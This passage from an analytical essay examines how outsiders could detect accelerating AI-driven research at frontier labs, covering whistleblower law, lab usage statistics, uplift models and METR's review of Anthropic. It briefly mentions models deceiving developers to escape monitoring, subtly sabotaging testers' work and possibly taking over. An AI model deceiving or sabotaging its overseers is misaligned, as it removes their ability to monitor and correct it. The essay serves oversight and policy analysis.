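The letter also suggests that leaks hadn't stopped. The researchers deny giving The Information a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say they don't know who did. If that is true, someone else was leaking information about unreleased work.

### What the law protects

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects any employee who reports a violation of it. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to act.

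Section 1107 of the California Labor Code defines critical safety incidents to include a loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but not faster research. An engineer who saw research triple in speed might not be a covered employee, and to be protected for reporting it would need reasonable cause to believe that the speedup posed a specific and substantial danger.

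Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law's narrow definition and lack of proper remedies. The law does require large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and it lets employees who win in court recover their legal fees.

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, Congress or a manager. An employee who won a case would get the job back with double back pay, and a company couldn't use a contract to take these rights away. But only one of the 23 members of the committee considering the bill has cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial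 Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft, also has a section on retaliation.

Even the Senate bill would leave out some of the people best placed to notice a takeoff. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it doesn't cover employees of outside evaluators, because the lab doesn't employ them or contract with them directly, even if it contracts with their organization. The bill also doesn't protect someone who goes to the public, even if the authorities have ignored an earlier report. It would protect neither a post like Coxon's nor an employee's disclosure to METR. It is also uncertain how the bill would treat shares that an employee hasn't yet received, which can be worth more than a salary in this industry.

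The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees at publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. It could protect someone who reported that a company was telling investors its research was going normally during a takeoff.

A general EU whistleblower directive from 2019 protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and, in some cases, people who go public, such as when the authorities haven't acted or the danger is imminent. But it applies to breaches of EU law, and a speedup isn't necessarily a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic also do most of their research in the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU.

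### Who would learn first

Outside evaluators might be the first to learn of a takeoff after a lab's own staff, if the company gave them access. Rivals could learn at about the same time, because researchers move between labs. Coxon had come to Anthropic from OpenAI, and Korbak had once worked at Anthropic. Former employees have to keep technical secrets, but a new employer can still notice what they expect to be possible. OpenAI also knew enough about Anthropic's computing to describe it in a memo to investors.

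The company's own government would probably know before the public. In June 2026, US officials approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 before anyone else could use it. But the essay questions whether every important decision-maker would be well informed, especially if the government made the project secret. Government testers might also fall behind, since they may lack access to the strongest models or avoid using them for fear they would subtly sabotage the testers' work.

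Foreign spies could also learn of a speedup early. The essay presents this as an objection, because a government has less reason to run a covert project if its adversaries will discover it anyway. The history of the atomic bomb suggests that the public would learn little from such spying. The Soviet Union had the British MAUD report in October 1941, but the public learned about the bomb only in August 1945. A state that learns a secret by spying has good reason to keep it, both to protect its agents and to catch up quietly.

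A rival lab might publicize another company's takeoff to win support for regulation, or say nothing while it tried to copy the methods. Journalists would be more likely to tell the public. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the OpenAI dismissals, and The Information published its story on unreleased model designs without the company's approval. But if only a few people knew about a takeoff, a newspaper might have trouble getting a second source, and the company could dismiss an early report as an exaggeration of the speedup it had already announced.

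## What companies report about AI in their own research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published figures in 2026 on how their own staff use AI, so outsiders have more than leaks to go on. OpenAI's figures were about a month old when published, making them one of the fastest signals available. But most of the figures measure how much researchers use AI, and using it ten times as much doesn't make research ten times faster. In a simple model, AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.1 to 2.6, depending on the figures used.

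### OpenAI's two studies

OpenAI's first study, published on September 6, 2026, counted agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time for one AI agent. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, or about 25 hours of agent time per eight-hour day. Until June, the agents together had run for fewer hours than the staff worked. OpenAI published a second study on November 18. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the study's October average as 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher, counting everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

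OpenAI also valued this use at the prices it charges customers. In August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October the figures were $2,400 and $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Some of the increase may come from staff switching to more expensive models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that a jump in late July happened because staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the spending chart shows that staff had the model about five or six weeks before its release.

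The most useful figures are OpenAI's on how often agents complete tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave agents, so better models are only one possible explanation. The rates also vary widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

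Agents can save time even when they need help. In the first study, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also found that researchers were asking for technical help less often on an internal channel, and one team had stopped holding office hours because agents could answer the questions. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' work.

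Staff interviewed for the November study criticized the agents' research judgment. They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If AI now contributes ideas as well as code, that matters more for a takeoff than another rise in spending, but the evidence is only what a few people told their employer.

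### Figures from Google and Anthropic

Google included data on its staff's use of AI in the model card released with Gemini 4 Argon. Naam compares these data with OpenAI's by how long a task can take a person before the AI's success rate falls below 80%. His ratios imply about nine minutes at Google and 12 at OpenAI.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day to its codebase as in 2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the new code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality.

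In March, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff to compare their output when using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

A later post, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, tries to measure how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that the share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad request while a human supervises. The index weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that staff chose to give to agents.

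### Why activity is not progress

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents ran. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds more than a workday to the total, even if nothing goes wrong, and so does one that spends the night on a bad idea. OpenAI cautioned that the pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with such figures. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day that humans worked. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, noted that it doesn't mean a threefold gain in productivity.

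Counts of the text that AI produces are even harder to interpret, because output can grow much more than the amount of work completed. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. If research had sped up by a similar factor, OpenAI would have done several decades of work, at its November 2025 pace, over the following year. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much output, which doesn't imply that the company was handling 13 times as many contracts.

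Even finished code may contribute little to research. When code takes less effort to write, people can do jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building exploratory tools and clearing up old problems. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them without AI, so it would be wrong to count them as saving four years of research time.

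Faster coding also leaves people with more to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Developers elsewhere seem to have had a similar experience. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI use raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on the number of software releases.

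### From researcher uplift to faster progress

To learn about a takeoff, an outsider has to convert researcher uplift into a progress speedup. In Cotra's model, algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of the uplift, while chips grow as before. If u is the uplift and algorithms used to supply a share a of the growth in effective compute, then

progress speedup = 1 + a(√u − 1).

By this formula, a doubling requires an uplift of 9 if a is one half and 6.25 if a is two thirds. Cotra's estimate is about 10, because labs use up the easy ideas sooner but still hire people at about the old rate. An uplift of 10 means each researcher works as if they had ten days for every real one. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because large teams spend more time coordinating and some work has to happen in order.

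Cotra mentions that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. OpenAI's November survey implies a much lower figure. The median respondent, out of 101, would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This means they value 60% of the team with agents about as much as the whole team without them, which implies an uplift of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The median respondent would also give up 30% of the team's computing power, which implies an uplift of only about 1.4 in Cotra's model.

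| Evidence | Researcher uplift | Progress speedup if algorithms supply half to two thirds of growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI survey, headcount question | 1.7 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic poll, March 2026 | 4 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff's informal reports, fall 2026 | 12 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

These speedups leave out the effect of using up easy ideas, so the true ones would be lower. Only the last row reaches a doubling, which is roughly what METR measured at Anthropic. Anthropic may really be further ahead, or its staff may be more enthusiastic. The questions also differ, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues even in a hypothetical trade, which would make the OpenAI figure too low.

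People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial in early 2025, METR had software developers do some tasks with AI and some without. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The models have improved a lot since then, and AI lab staff have more practice with them, but an informal estimate of 12 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

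### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone for an opinion. He started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code and assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. In the simplest version of his model,

research output = √(code × other work).

If code goes up eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8.

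This version assumes a particular relationship between coding and other work. They may be complements, so that more code is of little use without more thinking, or substitutes, so that a researcher can try many ideas in code instead of thinking hard about one. Kwa found that the choice between these assumptions hardly changes the answer once we know that code went up eightfold, as these three cases of his model show.

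| Coding and other work | Coding speed per hour | Time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 23 times faster | 17% | 2.7 |
| Simplest version | 8 times faster | 50% | 2.8 |
| Substitutes | 4.8 times faster | 83% | 2.9 |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers have little reason to write more code, so coding must have become extremely fast for their output to rise eightfold, and the time saved goes to other work. If they are substitutes, researchers spend most of their day coding, so a much smaller gain in speed produces the same amount of code. The uplift is nearly three in both cases.

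The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and the simplest version gives an uplift of 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues thought the code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that half of it might have very little value. That would make the increase about 2.7-fold and the uplift 1.6. AI may also help most with unimportant code, and people may write more code than they need because writing it has become fun.

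Kwa doesn't think wordier code can explain most of the increase in code per person at Anthropic. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, the amount per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, though the newer models weren't noticeably wordier. His central estimate for uplift, counting only help with coding, is about 2.5.

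In Cotra's model, an uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that its acceleration was well short of a doubling, but an uplift of 2.5 is far below the tenfold uplift that Cotra thinks the company needed by the fall. We can't tell from the volume of code what explains the gap. Uplift may have grown very quickly over the summer, AI may also have sped up the thinking and planning that Kwa's figure leaves out, or, as nostalgebraist suggested, much of the speedup may have come from training models to reason.

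### Naam's case against the benchmark forecasts

Naam thinks the companies' data undermine the most dramatic forecasts. Many forecasters rely on METR's measure of the longest task that AI can complete, and some estimate it for new models from their ECI scores. Applying this method to the models that staff were using, at an 80% success rate, Naam gets task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model as of September 1, the method gives 26.7 hours, compared with 12 minutes of real work at OpenAI. AI 2027, a well-known scenario of a rapid takeoff, gives task lengths more than 110 times either company's figure.

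He attributes the gap to the difference between tests and ordinary work, where a request may be vague or depend on things that only colleagues know. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

That conclusion depends heavily on the 80% threshold. An outsider can check this roughly with the success rates OpenAI published, by assuming that the two groups of tasks last 2.8 and 5.7 hours and that each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. In October the odds were 46:54 for the shorter tasks and 35:65 for the longer ones, and extending that curve gives the task length for any success rate.

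| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes in Naam's comparison, although it comes from only two data points and a long extrapolation. At 80%, agents hardly improved in seven months, but at 50%, the task length doubled about every five months, only a little slower than the four months Anthropic gives for the benchmark trend. So Naam is probably right that agents are much less reliable in real work than on tests, but the data don't show that all progress on real work is slow.

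Naam also responds to three objections from critics. One is that the ECI may not be the best basis for estimating task lengths. A bad conversion could exaggerate the gap, but the estimated lengths would have to be more than 30 times too long to explain all of it. If they were five times too long, the gap would still be about sevenfold at OpenAI and eightfold at Google.

Another objection is that some requests may be impossible for anyone to complete. Even a perfect agent would fail at these, which makes an 80% success rate very hard to reach. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what percentage of the tasks in its data were impossible, but if it were 30%, the same October success rates would imply that agents could complete 80% of possible tasks about 77 minutes long, nearly five times the 16 minutes above. Benchmark designers normally remove impossible tasks, so this could explain a good part of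 the gap.

The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If a takeoff began at Anthropic, data from the other two companies wouldn't reveal it. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI's studies, and he calls its redaction of METR's strongest evidence irresponsible. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended tasks in May. This doesn't show that Claude was better than OpenAI's models, because Anthropic sorted tasks by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI sorted them by length.

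Even if Naam is right about the size of the gap, research could still be speeding up. A researcher who has to correct an agent twice during a six-hour task may save five hours. Naam's argument is stronger against forecasts that AI will soon replace researchers than against METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some of the work these companies do in public. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex, so Epoch AI could examine each change and ask three AI models how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make it without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor made changes that the models estimated would have taken more than 24 hours. This supports the view that OpenAI's engineers have become more productive. But the estimates come from AI models, and the results may not apply to experiments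 on new training methods because Codex is a product.

Readers can also compare a company's statements with each other. *When AI builds itself* measures the eightfold increase in output per engineer from 2021 to 2025 in one place and from 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the choice of baseline affects the size of the increase. Similarly, Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's spending data, and readers could later see that the median grew by 62% between September and October, somewhat slower than the trend.

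The success rates are much harder to check. Outsiders can't see the tasks, so they can't tell how often OpenAI's classifier mistakes a failure for a success. In the September study, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents clearly succeeded at 40 out of 100 tasks, clearly failed at 40 and had uncertain results on 20. The reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI changed its method for the November study, so readers can't combine the two studies' results into one trend.

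The companies also have reasons to favor certain figures. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about its business, as an example of what customers could do with its products. High usage figures help sell AI, whereas evidence that progress has doubled can subject a company to stricter rules, including its own. A company could therefore publish impressive figures for activity and cautious ones for progress without reporting anything false.

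Labs have recently begun to publish a more direct measure of progress called pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. OpenAI released a chart of its models' loss in November, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's on December 4. Loss measures the models themselves, so running more agents doesn't improve it unless they find something useful. But it leaves out everything a model learns in later training, including much of its skill at coding and science, and outsiders have to trust the company's figures for unreleased models.

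Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such measurements. Until then, these reports are voluntary, and OpenAI gave no date for its next one. Two studies in ten weeks are too few to establish a schedule, so if a third never appeared, outsiders would have trouble telling whether OpenAI was hiding something or had lost interest.

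## What an evaluator found inside Anthropic and what outsiders had believed

Outsiders usually can't check a company's figures, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been before October 2025. Several well-known forecasters had expected a much smaller speedup, although Anthropic had published a figure similar to METR's in April. The estimate is very uncertain, and the public can't see most of the evidence for it.

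### The threshold and the two versions of the August report

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing or other inputs.

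METR had already found Anthropic's evidence on this subject inadequate when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, though it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

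Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. It also said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* welcomed the amount of new information Anthropic volunteered, assuming the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

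Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and that it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

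Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers couldn't know that the company thought it might already have crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, and considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

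### How METR studied Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). During the study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on its evaluation of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analyzing data.

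METR worked from records and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees, which let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

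These conflicts are a reason for caution, but it isn't obvious which way they would bias the estimate. A company about to sell shares might want to appear to be progressing quickly, but evidence of a doubling could put it over its own safety threshold.

### METR's estimates

Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate combines Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, with evidence METR could not publish.

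| Basis | Progress speedup |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The result is less certain than the 95% interval suggests, because the interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on METR's assumption about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Changing that assumption can produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So the AECI scores alone can't rule out a speedup of only 10%.

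METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep and favor a figure nearer 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Comparing its models with those of other developers would then understate Anthropic's progress, which would favor a figure nearer 1.9.

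METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's own contribution is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, before AI became the main cause. For example, a better training method might have raised the pace at first, and help from AI might have sustained it after those gains ran out.

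Anthropic staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The staff's informal estimate of a 12-fold uplift came from emoji votes in Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers had seen "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding may matter more for a takeoff than the doubling itself, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the details.

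### What Anthropic redacted and why

METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI.

Some of the missing evidence may support the opposite conclusion. dprkay noticed that one Anthropic researcher favored an explanation for the speedup other than AI, but that readers can't see what it was.

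Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

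The reason is believable, since rivals could use an estimate of which algorithmic improvements had helped most to decide where to look. Anthropic had been less restrictive with an earlier review of a different part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto that review but removed nothing. In the later study, METR saw much better evidence but could show the public a smaller part of it.

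Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

### Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold

Days after Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its threshold, Cotra wrote on November 6 that the company appeared to have met it already. Anthropic said in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, less than three months after telling the public that its research was not yet twice as fast. Its shares began trading on November 19.

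Anthropic based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the policy counts expected as well as observed speed, the company could declare the threshold met without agreeing that progress had already doubled.

METR and Anthropic also use different baselines. METR compares the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. For example, if the AECI rose an average of 15 points a year during METR's baseline period, 18 during its fastest sustained stretch, and 29 now, the speedup would be 1.9 by METR's method but 1.6 by the policy's.

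It is also unclear how much of a doubling AI has to cause. METR's figures imply that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, less than a doubling. But the policy requires only that the overall speedup be plausibly attributable to AI, so a company could argue that causing 80% of it is enough.

### What outsiders had expected

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published new forecasts less than three months before METR's study came out. Under its most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, there was less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. In late September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) still made the skeptic's case against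 rapid AI self-improvement.

These expectations were reasonable given the evidence about how much AI was helping researchers. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated, from outside the labs, that AI sped up research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 by the spring. In Cotra's model, a speedup of 1.6 makes overall progress only 1.13 to 1.18 times as fast.

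Outsiders had also learned to discount what staff reported. In *wunan's shortform*, participants discussed Anthropic's statement that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of two. One participant didn't believe it, because METR's trial had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. But even a true uplift of two would speed up progress only by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, which is within Greenblatt's range, so someone who trusted Anthropic's staff would still not have predicted that progress would double in speed.

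The low forecasts may also have been accurate for the spring. In one version of their new forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May. If the figure rose to 1.7 by November, evidence from the spring was out of date by the time anyone could test the forecast.

METR's study changed several people's minds. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speedup of 1.7 was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expected AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50% chance before 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he cited METR among other evidence and moved his estimate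 to 2030 or sooner.

According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), even Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff, was now warning that AI might take over within six to twelve months.

The size of these changes depends on how much people trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. Someone who thought there was a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 would reach 50% only if METR were 24 times as likely to report "about two" when the speedup was that large as when it was smaller. If METR were three times as likely, the probability would rise to just 11%. But the 4% came from one model, which the forecasters may have doubted before METR published anything.

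### The AECI graph with and without unreleased models

METR's graph shows AECI scores for Anthropic's public models and several unreleased ones. Mowshowitz thinks only the unreleased models' scores rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Adding the newest models raised the estimated speedup to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

The calculation below shows why the extra models matter. It assumes that the old trend was 15 points a year and that Mythos Preview brought a jump of six points above that trend in late February 2026, which is roughly the gap in Anthropic's figures. The third row uses dprkay's reading of the graph.

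| Reading of the graph | Points gained, October 2025 to October 2026 | Points gained in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 1.9 times the old one, no jump | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Jump, then the old slope | 21 | 15 |
| Jump, then a slope 1.63 times the old one | 26.5 | 24.5 |

By October, a jump alone would leave scores more than seven points below METR's trend, so strong unreleased models from the summer and fall are good evidence against that reading. The other two readings differ by only two points, which is less than the typical error in one score. Later models would not easily separate them either. With the noise and release schedule assumed in the earlier benchmark example, six more models over ten months would leave an error of about four points a year in the slope, as large as the difference between the two readings.

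Some of the unreleased models add little evidence. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same underlying models. They score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher than the public ones, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. Outsiders learn more from Model 4, which scores so well that dprkay assumes it belongs to the larger Mythos class. The case against a jump therefore depends on a small number of recent scores.

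METR's finding about training compute makes a jump harder to explain, since the obvious cause would be that Mythos Preview was an unusually large model. But METR may have meant only that compute was not growing faster than before, so one model could still have been larger than its predecessors. dprkay guesses that the pace had doubled by the fall but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. If so, METR's "about twice" is correct for October, but the speedup was smaller when most outsiders made their forecasts.

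### How much the public record had already shown

Outsiders had most of the numbers well before November. In April, Anthropic calculated an AECI speedup of 1.86 since Opus 4.5, almost the same as METR's 1.9. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's faster trend since late 2025 is also visible in the ordinary public index, without any internal models. In late September, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people, including METR's own staff, found the November result surprising.

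Revenue growth had sped up too, but it was a less reliable sign. Todd calculated in the spring that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so combined growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew any faster than before.

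In April, however, outsiders had good reason not to read the AECI figure as a sign of a takeoff, because it rested on few models and Anthropic attributed the speedup to human research. By November, METR had several more models to consider and judged that AI had become the main cause. Forecasters were therefore more wrong about the cause of the speedup than about its size, and Anthropic redacted the evidence about the cause.

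nostalgebraist's explanation, a delayed gain from training models to reason, partly fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. The disagreement is about what was keeping the pace high a year later, and outsiders can't resolve it from the graph, because both explanations predict roughly the same scores.

### What one company and one index can establish

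METR's study is good evidence that Anthropic's scores had been rising faster than before for about a year, and that this was not due to one lucky model. It is much weaker evidence about the AI industry, because METR had no comparable internal data from OpenAI or Google, which might be progressing faster or slower than Anthropic. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published an estimate, based on public models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. This estimate covers more companies, but it can't show how much each one's research has sped up or how much of the change is due to AI.

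The AECI measures well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely the scores track broader ability. A model might become much better at running experiments with clear answers while people still had to decide which experiments were worth running. Outsiders also can't recalculate the index, because Anthropic doesn't share most of the tests or any of its unreleased models.

Even a reliable doubling would not prove that a takeoff had begun, because the pace of progress could double once and then hold steady, as OpenAI's did after 2024. In a takeoff the speedup would keep growing, so evaluators would have to compare estimates from two dates. A rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November would fit a takeoff, but METR's range for October alone runs from 1.3 to 3, far wider than that change.

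## Which internal measurements would reveal a speedup

Evaluators can tell whether a speedup is growing only if a lab takes the same measurements at regular intervals. The most useful measurements would be how fast the lab's algorithms improve, and how many researchers and how much computing power it uses to improve them. These could reveal a growing speedup within two or three quarters. Staff use of AI might change sooner, but it is a poor measure of progress.

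### Fourteen possible metrics

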